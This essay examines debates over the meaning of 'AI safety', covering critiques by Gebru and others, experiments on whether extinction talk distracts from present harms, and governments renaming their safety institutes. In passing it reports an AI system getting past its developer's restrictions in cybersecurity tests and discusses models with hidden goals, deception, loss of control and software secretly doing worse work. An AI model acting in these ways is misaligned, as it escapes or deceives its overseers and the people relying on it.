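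Gebru published the essay in November 2022, soon after Bankman-Fried's cryptocurrency exchange collapsed, and argued that "research priorities follow the funding". Elon Musk, Peter Thiel and others had founded OpenAI with a $1 billion commitment and a mission to build "beneficial" AGI. OpenAI's GPT-3 then set off a race to build ever larger language models. Anthropic, which calls itself a safety company, had raised $704 million, mostly from billionaires she linked to effective altruism. Meanwhile, language models were producing hateful text and image generators were reinforcing stereotypes. She preferred projects like the one at Te Hiku Media, which built tools to revive the Māori language and licensed the data so that Māori benefit first.

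She charged that AI safety neglects people whom AI harms now, and that it helped to create the systems that harm them. The second charge gets less discussion, though a good deal of evidence supports it. Open Philanthropy funded OpenAI in its early years, and former OpenAI vice presidents of research and safety founded Anthropic. It is hard to know whether other companies would have built similar models soon afterwards anyway.

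The dispute intensified in 2023. In March, the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking AI companies to pause training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. More than 30,000 people signed it. *Views on AI aren’t binary* (Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas, 2023) describes how researchers working on present harms criticised the letter for dwelling on speculative risks. That June, an editorial in *Nature* urged people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday". *Big bang, low bar*, a 2024 reply, quotes the editorial's view that such "fearmongering narratives" were not constructive.

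Lazar and Nelson (2023) made a milder criticism in *AI safety on whose terms?*, published in *Science* in July. Seth Lazar is a philosopher, and Alondra Nelson is the former White House official who defended the broad meaning of "AI safety" to Albergotti. They argued that the technical agenda for AI safety couldn't answer some critical questions, and that only a "sociotechnical" approach could limit both the current and potential dangers of advanced AI. This approach studies a system together with the people and institutions around it. Data & Society's *Why AI Safety Requires a Sociotechnical Approach* points out that safety engineers have long worked this way, so Lazar and Nelson were in effect asking AI safety to become more like the older safety fields.

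Gebru went further in a 2024 paper with the philosopher Émile P. Torres. They coined "TESCREAL" for seven overlapping movements: transhumanism, Extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. In a discussion for Truthdig's *What's Behind the Race to Create Artificial General Intelligence?*, they explained that the acronym was partly a convenience, because people like Bostrom had ties to so many of these movements that listing them each time was unmanageable.

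In *The TESCREAL Bundle*, DAIR (the research institute that Gebru founded) summarises the paper's claim that the drive to build AGI has its roots in twentieth-century Anglo-American eugenics. Gebru and Torres argue that racist, ableist and other discriminatory attitudes remain widespread among the people building AGI, and that these people use the language of "safety" to "evade accountability".

### The argument in premises

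These critics don't all say the same thing, but their complaints fit together into one argument:

1. "AI safety" has come to mean the prevention of speculative future harm.
2. Attention, money and access to policymakers are limited.
3. So when the label attracts them to future harm, less is left for people whom AI harms now.
4. This suits the companies that build AI, because it makes their products look powerful and takes scrutiny off their present conduct.

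The first premise is true of only some uses of the term. It fits the American state laws on frontier models, but not the White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, as Wang notes, or most of the research that Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh first reviewed. Some critics dislike the label even when politicians define it broadly. Kamala Harris's speech at the time of the Bletchley summit covered threats to individuals and communities as well as to humanity, but Chen (2023), in *The Siren Song of “AI Safety”*, complained that it still anchored policy to the idea of "safe AI".

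"Speculative" and "future" also describe AI safety's concerns less well than they did in 2022. Extinction is still hypothetical, but in OpenAI's 2026 cybersecurity tests an AI system did get past its developer's restrictions. Bristow and colleagues object to sorting harms by date. They argue that discrimination, a supposedly "near-term" problem, will continue for the foreseeable future, while a "long-term" problem such as loss of control could do serious damage within ten years. They add that "near-term" can sound belittling, as if people who worry about bias were short-sighted.

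### Money and access

AI safety has received far more philanthropic money than AI ethics from at least one kind of donor. In August 2023, the Ford Foundation made multi-year grants of $1.33 million to the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI, and $1.1 million to DAIR. Coefficient Giving's grants for AI safety are much larger.

But the imbalance in funding doesn't show that AI safety took money from AI ethics. If effective altruists stopped funding AI safety, they would probably give the money to pandemic prevention or mosquito nets rather than research on fair lending. The Ford Foundation's grants also came a few months after newspapers had widely reported warnings of extinction, and that November ten American foundations announced more than $200 million for work on AI's present harms. The warnings don't seem to have deterred those donors, though nobody knows what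 they would have given otherwise.

The critics have a better case about access to government, which is scarcer because a minister can meet only so many people. Britain put £100 million into a taskforce on frontier AI in 2023, and the Edinburgh Futures Institute drew attention to the expertise it sought. The taskforce wanted an advisory board from AI research and national security, and said it was "hiring technical AI experts into government at start-up speed". At the Bletchley summit, three of the four round tables on risk were about dangers from frontier models, such as misuse and loss of control, and the fourth was about democracy, human rights and fairness.

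The organisers defended this choice by saying that existing international bodies and national governments could handle bias and misinformation better. That division of work is reasonable as long as those bodies and governments do their share.

### Does talk of extinction distract people?

In *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025), Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues went step by step through the argument that warnings about existential risk distract from present harms, and judged it "largely unsupported". They point out that politicians kept dealing with present harms when the warnings were most prominent. Biden's executive order covered bias, fraud and job losses. In 2024, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed bills on deepfakes but vetoed SB 1047, which addressed catastrophic risks. Risto Uuk works for the Future of Life Institute, which has an obvious stake in the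 question.

Newsom's veto became weaker evidence a year later, when he signed a narrower law on catastrophic risk. But that law doesn't show that legislators neglected other kinds of harm.

The most direct test is *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025), by two political scientists at the University of Zurich. They ran three online experiments with 10,800 people in all: 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and another 4,800 Americans in June.

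Some participants read five headlines, with short introductions, about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. Others read five about AI's present harms or five about its benefits, and a control group read none. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that they would read alike. Depending on the experiment, participants then rated how capable AI was of causing several kinds of outcome, how likely those outcomes were within ten years, and how much they would matter.

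If talk of extinction distracts from present harms, people who read about it should rate those harms lower. The table shows how much their ratings changed.

| Rating of present harms | First measured | Repeated in June |
|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause them (1 to 5) | +0.18 (February) | +0.12 |
| Their likelihood (1 to 10) | +0.36 (May) | +0.07 |
| Their impact (1 to 10) | −0.42 (May) | +0.11 |

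Of these changes, only the rise of 0.18 in February is clearly significant after correction for the many hypotheses Hoes and Gilardi tested. Only the fall of 0.42 looks like distraction, but it just missed the usual significance threshold (an adjusted *p* of 0.051, against 0.05) and disappeared in the larger experiment a month later. Participants also thought AI was both more able and more likely to cause present harms than existential ones, whichever headlines they had read.

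Reading about extinction doesn't seem to make the public care less about bias or job losses. This is good evidence against one version of the third premise, but critics such as Gebru were mainly worried about funders, companies and governments, which the experiments didn't study. The ratings also don't require trade-offs, since a participant can give every risk nine out of ten, while a foundation with $10 million has to choose how to divide it. Hoes was careful to say in the University of Zurich's announcement that discussion of long-term risks doesn't "automatically" come at the expense of present ones.

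The LessWrong post *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* goes further, arguing that claims of distraction are generally false, though it admits that distraction sometimes happens. The idea is plausible, since someone who has just learned that a chatbot can deceive people may start to worry about both scams and takeovers. The rise of 0.18 fits this idea, but the rise was smaller in June and no longer clearly distinguishable from chance.

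Swoboda and colleagues accept that there can also be trade-offs. A team worried about bias might spend its time removing toxic material from the training data, while a team worried about a model with hidden goals might think this does nothing for its problem. If the company can fund only one team's work, the other team's work won't get done.

### Who benefits?

Bristow and colleagues list several ways companies gain from talk of existential risk. It makes their products sound powerful, which helps them attract investors and staff. It can also justify expensive rules that only large companies can follow, or steer regulators towards imaginary future systems and away from copyright and surveillance. A researcher can serve these interests without meaning to.

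Swoboda and colleagues reply that industries usually play down the dangers of their products, as tobacco and energy companies did. A company that wants to avoid regulation takes a risk by telling politicians that its product might kill everyone. They also cite a complaint by OpenAI whistleblowers that the company used restrictive agreements to stop staff from warning regulators. They take this as a sign that OpenAI wanted less discussion of all harms. That inference is weak, because a company could silence its employees and still talk about superintelligence in public.

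The distraction argument can also be useful to companies. Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, said that AI's current problems deserved full attention and was sceptical of "futuristic" predictions. Meta was releasing powerful models at the time and had good reason to want fewer rules to prevent catastrophes. If a company's interest in a claim counted against it, both sides would have to give up their arguments.

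### What an idea's origins can show

The same difficulty arises with TESCREAL. Even if Gebru and Torres are right that the wish to build AGI descends partly from eugenics, that wouldn't show whether an AGI would be dangerous. Karl Pearson, who developed the correlation coefficient, was a eugenicist, but researchers who study algorithmic bias still use correlations.

An idea's history can still show where to look for blind spots. People who have never been refused a loan by a computer may underestimate how much it matters, and some critics say that elites focus on extinction because it is the only harm from AI likely to reach them. It is sensible to check what those people left out. Gebru and Torres also claim that discriminatory attitudes remain common in the movement to build AGI, but this needs evidence about people working now. Bristow and colleagues note that even critics of TESCREAL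 admit they are unsure how many AI developers hold these views.

Bristow and colleagues suggest using the philosopher John Rawls's distinction between a concept and a conception. Nearly everyone accepts the concept of justice, but people have different conceptions of what it requires. Similarly, someone could reject the TESCREAL conception of AI safety, with its hopes for AGI, but keep the general concept. *The TESCREAL Bundle*, Jaiswal's (2025) summary of the paper, describes one such objection, to building a system whose uses nobody has defined. Dobbe makes much the same objection from a safety engineering standpoint, without mentioning eugenics.

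Bristow and colleagues think the two sides differ most on a factual question, how likely AI is to escape human control. People in AI safety tend to think it will happen eventually if the technology keeps improving, while people in AI ethics tend to think the chance is negligible for the foreseeable future. The two sides also differ in values, with safety researchers leaning towards helping the greatest number, including future generations, and ethics researchers towards helping those who are worst off. Experiments with headlines can't settle either disagreement.

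### How far apart are the two communities?

Roytburg and Miller tried to measure the divide. They started with 102,329 conference papers and kept those that matched at least one of 114 safety keywords or 102 ethics keywords. A language model then removed irrelevant papers. Only 9.5% of the remaining papers matched both lists.

An author counted as a safety researcher if all of that person's papers matched only safety keywords, and as an ethics researcher if they all matched only ethics keywords. Everyone else was classed as "mixed". Of the collaborations involving a safety researcher, 73.5% were with another safety researcher. Of those involving an ethics researcher, 68.2% were with another ethics researcher.

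These figures are weaker evidence of two closed camps than they appear, because Roytburg and Miller's definitions guarantee some separation. Under these definitions, a pure safety researcher and a pure ethics researcher can never have written a paper together, because the paper would have to belong to both categories at once. If a safety researcher writes a paper on fairness with an ethics researcher, for example, the paper matches an ethics keyword, so the safety researcher becomes "mixed".

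Roytburg and Miller also looked at who connects the two fields by finding the shortest chain of co-authors between each safety researcher and each ethics researcher. The best-connected 1% of authors, about 46 people, were on 58.0% of these chains. Roytburg and Miller conclude that contact between the fields depends on a few brokers and would be fragile without them.

The comparison figures make this less striking. When Roytburg and Miller shuffled the labels at random, so that "safety" and "ethics" no longer meant anything, the top 1% were still on 52.9% of the chains. Most academic networks have a few very prolific authors, and most of the concentration seems to come from that. When they removed the 100 best-connected authors, the share of chains through the top 1% fell to zero, but it did so in the shuffled network as well. (The abstract says that 5% of papers account for more than 85%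 of the connections, but the table behind this figure counts authors.)

The gap is modest on another of their measures. Five or fewer co-authorship steps linked 16.9% of pairs made up of one safety researcher and one ethics researcher, compared with 21.5% in the shuffled network. Co-authorship also misses people who read each other's work but don't write together. The two communities seem separate, but probably less so than the headline figure of 83.1% suggests.

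### Problems they share

The later study by Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh looked at the content of papers instead of their authors. They compared their safety papers with 1,770 ethics papers, everything two leading AI ethics conferences had published since 2018. They used software to find common terms and topics. Then one of them read the title and abstract of every paper, in random order to reduce bias, and assigned up to three types of risk and three types of remedy to each.

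They found seven types of risk that both fields study, though usually from different angles:

| Shared problem | Typical concern in ethics papers | Typical concern in safety papers |
|---|---|---|
| Models nobody can interpret | People get no useful explanation of a decision | Developers can't monitor or control the model |
| Wrong specifications | Misunderstandings between people and systems, and bias that appears in use | Mistakes about what a system should do or can do |
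| Poor benchmarks | Tests that miss unfair results | Tests that miss misuse or uncontrolled behaviour |
| Weak governance | Nobody is liable for harm | Systems don't stay reliable throughout their life |
| Opaque training data | Copyrighted, illegal or abusive material | What the model memorises and how it generalises |
| Changing data | A fair system becomes unfair | A capable system starts to fail |
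| Malicious use | Deepfakes and unethical commands, and more recently jailbreaks | Jailbreaks and poisoned data |

The two fields' remedies overlap in five areas: learning human values, resisting misuse, the mathematics of AI systems, interaction between people and AI, and methods for explaining models. A tool that finds the part of a network responsible for deception might also find the part that treats women's job applications differently. But ethics papers mostly present explanations as a way to hold people to account when a system fails, while safety papers present them as a way to prevent the failure.

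Some subjects appear almost entirely in one field's work. Ethics researchers often involve the people a system affects in designing it, which safety researchers hardly ever do. Safety researchers read models' written reasoning for signs of trouble, a practice Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh didn't find in the ethics papers. Ethics papers also cover working conditions and the environment much more than safety papers do, while safety papers give more space to what might happen after AGI.

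The two fields may be converging. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh measured how similar the abstracts were each year and found that safety papers had moved closer to the average ethics paper. They warn that this may partly reflect researchers using the same AI tools to polish their prose. The categories are also broad, so two papers on "interpretability" might have no useful connection.

### Three kinds of bridge

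Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh describe four ways of handling the dispute. People can attack the other side, ignore it, attend the same conferences without really talking to it, or look for common ground while being open about what they still disagree on. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh favour the last, which they call "critical bridging", and distinguish three forms of it.

Stanford held a two-day workshop in November 2023 to bring safety researchers together with researchers on fairness and ethics, according to Stanford HAI's *Workshop on Sociotechnical AI Safety* (2024). The International Association for Safe and Ethical AI, a newer professional body, includes both safety and ethics in its name. A single broad definition of the field, like the one Harding and Kirk-Giannini defend, would also help the two communities work together.

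Bridging worldviews is more ambitious, because it means reconciling moral and political beliefs. A longtermist and someone who gives priority to the worst off would have to agree on how much future people count, or at least on how to make decisions despite disagreeing about that.

Bridging problems means finding a technical or policy problem that both groups already have and working on it together. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh back this form of bridging because researchers can begin without settling their moral differences, and they expect shared work to create shared communities later. It also keeps the two groups from inventing the same method separately. They chose it partly because studying the communities or their beliefs would take sociological and anthropological research, which is incomplete for AI safety (the work by Ahmed and colleagues is one example) and mostly missing for AI ethics.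 Their map shows that shared problems exist, but it doesn't show that working on them will reduce hostility.

Roytburg and Miller suggest a benchmark that a model passes only if it both resists jailbreaks and treats different groups fairly. They also suggest that conferences hold joint tracks that require technical and social scientists to write papers together, with reviewers from both fields. *Research Agenda for Sociotechnical Approaches to AI Safety* proposes projects where the two sides' aims overlap. Bristow and colleagues would like more "surprising validators", people who publicly acknowledge when they agree with the other side. For example, an ethics researcher who admits that recent progress in AI isn't all hype may persuade colleagues whom a safety researcher couldn't.

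Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh acknowledge that open confrontation is sometimes more useful than cooperation, for example when a compromise would let a company look responsible without changing anything. They also suspect that funding and lobbying drive much of the hostility, in which case a joint benchmark won't remove the cause. Roytburg and Miller observe that even the new association's call for papers tends to put safety and ethics in separate tracks.

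## How governments and politicians use the term

Governments began to drop the name "AI safety" while researchers argued over whether the field neglects present harms. Britain and the United States both announced an AI Safety Institute in November 2023, and by June 2025 both had removed "safety" from their institutes' names. In September 2026, President Donald Trump also ordered federal agencies to stop saying "artificial intelligence."

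Britain replaced "safety" with "security". The words are close in ordinary English, but specialists use them for different problems.

### Safety, security and misuse

*AI Safety vs. AI Security* (Lin, Sun and Shroff, 2025) distinguishes the two by intent. It defines AI safety as a system's ability to avoid causing unintended harm, even if its goals, inputs or training data are imperfect, and AI security as its ability to withstand deliberate attacks on its data, algorithms or operations.

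A chatbot that gives wrong medical advice because of gaps in its training data has a safety problem, while a company whose model a rival can steal has a security problem. If a hacker takes over a self-driving car and crashes it, the failure is both, because a security breach caused the accident.

The distinction matters because a defence against accidents may not work against an enemy. Suppose Alice sends Bob a message over a noisy line. She can add a checksum, a short number calculated from the message. If noise garbles a few letters, the checksum Bob calculates from what he receives almost certainly won't match Alice's, so he will know that something went wrong. But the checksum won't stop Eve, who wants to deceive Bob, because she can change the message and calculate a new checksum to match. Alice needs a message authentication code to detect Eve's changes, because it also depends on a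 secret key that only she and Bob know.

Similarly, testers who ask a chatbot thousands of typical questions will find many of its ordinary mistakes but may miss the strange wording that an attacker would spend a week looking for. The two aims can also conflict. Lin and colleagues point out that making a model more transparent helps developers find faults but also helps attackers find weaknesses.

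The International AI Safety Report, the expert review that Dobbe criticised, uses "safety" much more broadly, to include preventing people from using AI "for nefarious purposes" such as cyberattacks and disinformation. The British government's definition for the Bletchley summit was just as broad, because it covered both deliberate and accidental harm.

Politicians often use "AI security" in yet another sense. Suppose a fraudster uses an ordinary chatbot to write convincing emails to pensioners. This doesn't fit Lin and colleagues' definition of security, because he hasn't attacked the chatbot, or their definition of safety, because he means to do harm. They do say, though, that misuse often lies where the two fields meet. A minister would probably call it a security matter because it involves a crime.

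Lin and colleagues classify a superhuman system with the wrong goals as a safety problem, because nobody intended the harm. A government that took the word "security" literally could therefore exclude the risk that many AI safety researchers worry about most.

### One word in Chinese

The Center for AI Policy's *AI Safety Is Becoming AI Security* (2025), an article from an American advocacy group, notes that English is one of the few languages that separate safety from security. Chinese uses one word, *anquan*, for both, including in discussions of AI. Spanish *seguridad* and German *Sicherheit* also cover both meanings.

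When Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute, the literal Chinese translation of the name stayed the same. A Chinese reader would need an explanation to know that the name had changed.

The ambiguity could also cause trouble in an agreement. If Britain and China promised to tell each other about serious AI "safety" incidents, British officials might expect to hear about a model that had escaped its developer's control. Chinese officials who read *anquan* as "security" might expect to hear about foreign hackers who had broken into a Chinese company's systems, which British intelligence agencies might prefer not to discuss. Each side could then accuse the other of breaking the agreement, when the two had only understood it differently.

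The ambiguity can also help, because a loose word may make it easier for rivals to agree to the same text. China and the United States both agreed to the Bletchley Declaration. But if a text requires signatories to do something specific, such as report an incident within three days, it should describe the incident rather than rely on either word. Translators can add a phrase such as "accidental failures" where the difference matters.

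### The summits lose the word

The first summit in the series, held at Bletchley Park, was the only one called simply the AI Safety Summit. South Korea co-hosted the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, which produced a declaration on "safe, innovative and inclusive" AI. France held the AI Action Summit in Paris in February 2025, and India held the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi a year later.

The new names partly reflect what each host wanted. France wanted investment, and India wanted to discuss what AI could do for poorer countries. Safety went from being the reason for the summit to one item on a long agenda, although the first full edition of the International AI Safety Report still came out in time for the Paris meeting.

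In Paris on 11 February 2025, US vice president JD Vance told the other delegates, "I'm not here this morning to talk about AI safety," and said he had come to talk about AI opportunity. He argued that the future of AI would be won by building things like power stations and factories, not by "hand-wringing about safety."

Vance added that not all concerns about safety would "go out the window". He also said that when a very large company asks for safety regulation, governments should consider whether the rules would benefit the public or the company. Some critics on the left make almost the same argument, as Bristow and colleagues found when they listed the ways that talk of existential risk can help big AI companies. Vance concluded that governments should regulate less, whereas researchers in AI ethics usually want more regulation of the products companies already sell.

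The United States and Britain declined to sign the declaration that ended the Paris summit. Britain complained that the text lacked practical detail on global governance and didn't deal properly with national security.

### What changed at the institutes

Britain renamed its institute three days after Vance's speech. The United States followed in June, when the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, announced the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The full title of the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) calls the centre "Pro-Innovation, Pro-Science".

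The table compares what each institute was supposed to do before and after its first change of name.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Britain | Test advanced models, do safety research and share information. Its subjects included misuse, effects on society and loss of control. | Concentrate on biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. Bias and freedom of speech are out of scope. |
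| United States | Define the risks of AI and give guidance on reducing them. | Act as industry's main contact in government for testing. Look for "demonstrable risks" in cybersecurity, biology and chemical weapons, and for foreign influence through rivals' AI. |

Both governments kept testing AI for weapons and hacking risks. Britain dropped bias from its work, and the United States moved from advising on risks in general to working with companies on a shorter list of them.

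The Center for AI Policy worried that Britain's new list contained only harms with a clear perpetrator. A model might also fail by itself while running a water system or a financial market. Its article argues that ignoring this would be like worrying only about who is flying an aeroplane and not whether the aeroplane is safe.

The British institute has kept working on such failures. In July 2025 it launched a fund of about £15 million for research on alignment, which concerns how a model behaves when nobody is misusing it. The institute's work is therefore broader than its new name or list suggests, and the change seems to have hurt research on bias more than research on loss of control.

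People disagreed about the American change from the start. Nextgov's *Commerce rebrands its AI Safety Institute* (2025) reported that the centre would pay more attention to the potential of commercial AI while still evaluating its safety. Broadband Breakfast's *AI Safety Institute Renamed Center for AI Standards and Innovation* (2025) described a turn towards national security and deregulation. A presentation by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025) confirmed that the centre would stay within that agency.

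The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation welcomed "the continuation of the Institute's core mission under a new name", as MacKenzie reported in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*. But Carvao (2025), writing for the Harvard Kennedy School, thought the new name marked a real change of priorities, from reducing long-term risk and public accountability towards innovation, speed and international competition.

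Both readings were reasonable in the summer of 2025, but later events fit Carvao's better. By November 2026 the centre had been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). According to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026), an Associated Press story, officials had asked the centre's staff to report informally to a White House office, which raised doubts about its independence. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026), another version of the story, reported that the centre had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research.

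The end of publication probably matters more than either new name. Whatever its name, a centre can test whether a model helps people make chemical weapons, but outsiders can't judge the tests without seeing the results. The White House has also kept its own plans private. It finalised a voluntary framework for testing frontier models in August 2026 but still hadn't released it in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. The framework shows that the administration has not given up on testing for dangerous abilities, even though its officials often attack the people who ask for it.

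### "Safety" and the charge of censorship

American opponents of AI safety first connected it with political bias. The dispute over Google's image generator in early 2024 made some of them suspect that "safety" meant imposing progressive opinions on chatbots. When Trump returned to office in January 2025, he replaced Biden's approach with an order calling for AI free from "ideological bias or engineered social agendas". In Paris, Vance promised that nobody would turn American AI into a tool for "authoritarian censorship".

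Lutnick made the same connection when he renamed the US institute. In the statement quoted by CIO Dive, he complained that people had long used national security as an excuse for "censorship and regulations" and said these standards would no longer limit innovators. The following month, Trump signed an order called "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government".

Lutnick's charge was a weak description of the institute, which had no power to censor a chatbot or fine its maker. Companies let it test their models under voluntary agreements. It is fair to worry that voluntary government standards tend to become compulsory in practice, because insurers and courts start to expect them, but that worry is about regulation and has little to do with censorship.

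The charge was more plausible as a complaint about "safety" in general. Chatbot companies use the word for both content rules and tests on weapons, so a politician who dislikes the content rules can easily present the whole subject as censorship. The Center for AI Policy observed that, for some people, the term had grown to include emotional harm, which is a very partisan issue in the United States. Britain's decision to exclude bias and freedom of speech made its institute harder to attack this way.

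### From "woke" to "effective altruism"

In 2026 the Trump administration shifted to another target, starting with a dispute over a military contract between Anthropic and the Department of War, the administration's name for the Department of Defense.

Anthropic did not want the military to use its model, Claude, for mass surveillance of Americans or in fully autonomous weapons. The defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, demanded access for every lawful purpose and gave the company until 5:01 p.m. on Friday 27 February to agree. He threatened that if it refused, he would label it a "supply-chain risk", which would force military contractors to cut ties with it. The government normally reserves that label for companies from hostile countries, such as China's Huawei. Fortune (2026) described Anthropic's terms that week as "seemingly woke demands for AI safety", so the older accusation of wokeness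 was still in use.

Anthropic didn't give in, and on 27 February Hegseth announced on X that he would apply the label. He accused the company of hiding behind "the sanctimonious rhetoric of 'effective altruism'" to force the military into submission. His post, which includes the pun "defective altruism", is on the Effective Altruism Forum under the title *Department of War*. Anthropic replied the same day, in *Statement on the comments from Secretary of War Pete Hegseth* (2026), that it supported all other lawful uses of AI for national security.

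Effective altruism explains little about this dispute. Its members are best known in AI for worrying about extinction, but someone can oppose mass surveillance without having heard of the movement. Chris Coons, a Democratic senator who helps oversee the military budget, called Anthropic's two limits "commonsense policies" and said that large majorities of Americans supported them (Office of Senator Chris Coons, *Ranking Member Coons statement on Pentagon–Anthropic dispute*, 2026).

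Emil Michael, the department's chief technology officer, gave a more specific reason in March. He said Anthropic's models would "pollute" the supply chain because the company had built a "different policy preference" into them, as The Decoder's *US War Department CTO says Anthropic's AI models "pollute" the supply chain* reports. He cited Claude's "constitution", the document that sets out its ethics, as an example, and feared that soldiers might get ineffective weapons or body armour as a result.

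An army needs to know that its software won't secretly do a worse job when a task conflicts with the values it was trained to have. AI safety researchers would call that a failure of alignment, so Michael's complaint is close to one of their own concerns. But his complaint is about how Claude behaves, while the negotiations had broken down over what the contract would allow people to do with Claude. A contract could include the same two restrictions even if the model followed every order.

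### September 2026

The attacks spread beyond Anthropic in September, after several leaders of AI companies called for slower development because of catastrophic risks. On 14 September, Trump told Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, that "the robots will not be taking over" and that the whole thing was a hoax. On social media he compared fears about AI to "Russiagate" and his own impeachments.

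By the next day the Department of War had posted the slogan "Americanism, not effective altruism" on X. Michael told Fox News that effective altruism and the push for AI safety came from a "deep-rooted ideology that is pretty dystopian". *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman* (Scribner, 2026) reports both statements, along with the view of David Sacks, a Trump adviser on AI, that groups linked to effective altruism belong to a "Doomer Industrial Complex". On 17 September, *Behind the Trump administration's pro-AI meme campaign* (Gold, 2026) described an organised effort to cast effective altruists as the enemy.

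News reports have sometimes added Hegseth to this group. Forlini quotes his words about "sanctimonious rhetoric" next to the September posts without giving a date. Hegseth wrote those words in February about one company's contract, while the September statements were about a whole movement and anyone who shared its fears.

The administration's main stated reason is competition with China. It argues that if the United States slows down and China doesn't, China will have the most capable AI and the military power that comes with it. This is a serious objection to the United States slowing down alone. It is a weaker objection to an international slowdown, because China would have to slow down too, but Trump rejected that as well. To justify rejecting an international slowdown, someone would have to argue that China would cheat or that nobody could check whether it complied. Forlini mentions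 another motive, the fear that slower development would bring down a stock market that AI companies have pushed up.

Critics think the attacks are meant to discredit wider public worry about AI before it leads to legislation. Effective altruism is a useful target because it is unfamiliar and its members mostly lean left. Some have supported open borders, a position that hostile social media posts can cite. Forlini also reports a worry that the attacks could break up an agreement on AI rules that was slowly forming between the parties. The campaign doesn't seem to have reduced public concern about AI, which rose in polls taken during it.

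Outsiders can't easily tell how much of this is strategy. Trump may believe that an AI takeover is a hoax, and the officials who attack effective altruism may also find it useful to have an opponent with a strange name. Either way, they have made a disagreement about risk sound like a question of loyalty to the country.

Some people who oppose Trump dislike effective altruism even more than he does. In *What's the Matter With Effective Altruism?*, written for the left-wing magazine *The Nation*, Futrelle (2026) thinks the movement has far worse faults than gloom about AI. In *The Sudden Return of Effective Altruism*, Gyauch-Lewis (2026) argues that it gave Silicon Valley's rich a justification for hoarding wealth. Olvera noticed that much of the movement itself wasn't speaking up while the administration and the media singled it out.

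### More than two sides

People who follow the news could easily conclude that the debate is between the Trump administration and effective altruists. McQue (2026), in *The AI safety debate is confusing*, a guide for the American broadcaster NPR, rejects the idea of two opposing sides and describes a range of competing voices and ideologies. Six people appear in its illustration, and they would be hard to sort into two teams:

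- Timnit Gebru, who thinks talk of extinction draws attention from people whom AI harms now;
- Dario Amodei, who warns about AI and runs a company that builds it;
- David Sacks, who thinks the warnings will help China;
- Steve Bannon, Trump's former chief strategist, who has signed a call to prohibit superintelligence;
- Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks who left Google to warn about them, and who signed the same call;
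- Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist who opposed SB 1047, California's vetoed bill on catastrophic risks.

Who agrees with whom depends on the question. Bannon and Sacks both support Trump, but Bannon agrees with Hinton about banning superintelligence. Gebru and Sacks both distrust effective altruists, but she wants more rules for companies and he wants fewer.

Schneier on Security's *The A.I. Wars Have Three Factions, and They All Crave Power* (2023) described three groups: people who worry about far-future risks, people who worry about the practical harm chatbots and deepfakes do now, and people motivated by profit or national security. That scheme still works fairly well for researchers and companies, but it has no obvious place for Bannon or for a voter who mainly objects to a data centre in her town.

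### "Super Intelligence"

The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) announced on 29 September that Trump had signed an order replacing the term "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence", or "SI". *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'* (Compton, 2026) reports that technology executives signed a separate "SI accord" the same day. People who fear an AI takeover use the new name for the most dangerous kind of AI. Trump had called such a takeover a hoax two weeks earlier.

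Trump's order applies the term "Super Intelligence" to everything that US law already calls artificial intelligence, rather than using it in Bostrom's sense. The legal definition includes any machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions for goals that people set, such as a program that recommends films. An official who wanted to warn about superintelligence in Bostrom's sense would now need a different word.

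The order applies to websites, reports and letters, but not to statutes, which only Congress can change. In October the State Department extended the new term to emails, speeches and job titles, as DiMolfetta and Heckman (2026) report in *State Department orders staff to call AI 'super intelligence'*. NIST, which houses the former AI Safety Institute, now titles its general page on AI *Super intelligence* (2017). The page dates from 2017, and staff edited it the day after the order.

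Compliance has been patchy elsewhere. Giella (2026), in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*, found a State Department page that calls a project an effort on "Super Intelligence" and then uses "AI" four times. Half of the 12 research projects in an Energy Department announcement still had "AI" in their names.

Trump has called people who keep saying "artificial intelligence" the enemy. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, told state agencies to keep using the term whatever the federal government does. Ted Lieu, a Democratic congressman, promised that Congress would use "SI" only for a frontier model that had reached, or come close to, real superintelligence. Senator Bernie Sanders wants to ban superintelligence, while Trump uses the word for something to celebrate.

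Even Trump responded to the name with a warning on 4 December. "Sometimes it might be too super," he said. "We have to be a little bit careful with that."

### The midterms and the call for human control

The attacks on AI safety didn't clearly win votes. Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026 and will take control in January. The news site Transformer judged that campaign groups funded by the AI industry had done poorly and groups in favour of AI safety had done well. It also judged that strong federal legislation had become much more likely. Any such law would still need Trump's signature, or enough votes to override his veto.

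The result did not show what voters thought of effective altruism, though. Transformer also thought AI had decided few votes outside some local races and ballot measures. The law firm WilmerHale found that candidates of both parties had talked about lost jobs, electricity bills that voters blamed on data centres, and children's use of chatbots. A candidate can campaign on all three without mentioning AI safety, and a researcher who studies models with hidden goals might not consider any of them part of the field.

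Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, spoke of control instead. On 30 November he called on countries to agree that humans must always keep control of AI, and warned that AI might soon be able to improve itself without human direction. He plans to use Britain's 2027 presidency of the G20 group of large economies to seek a "Manchester Compact" covering human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks, and using AI for good purposes.

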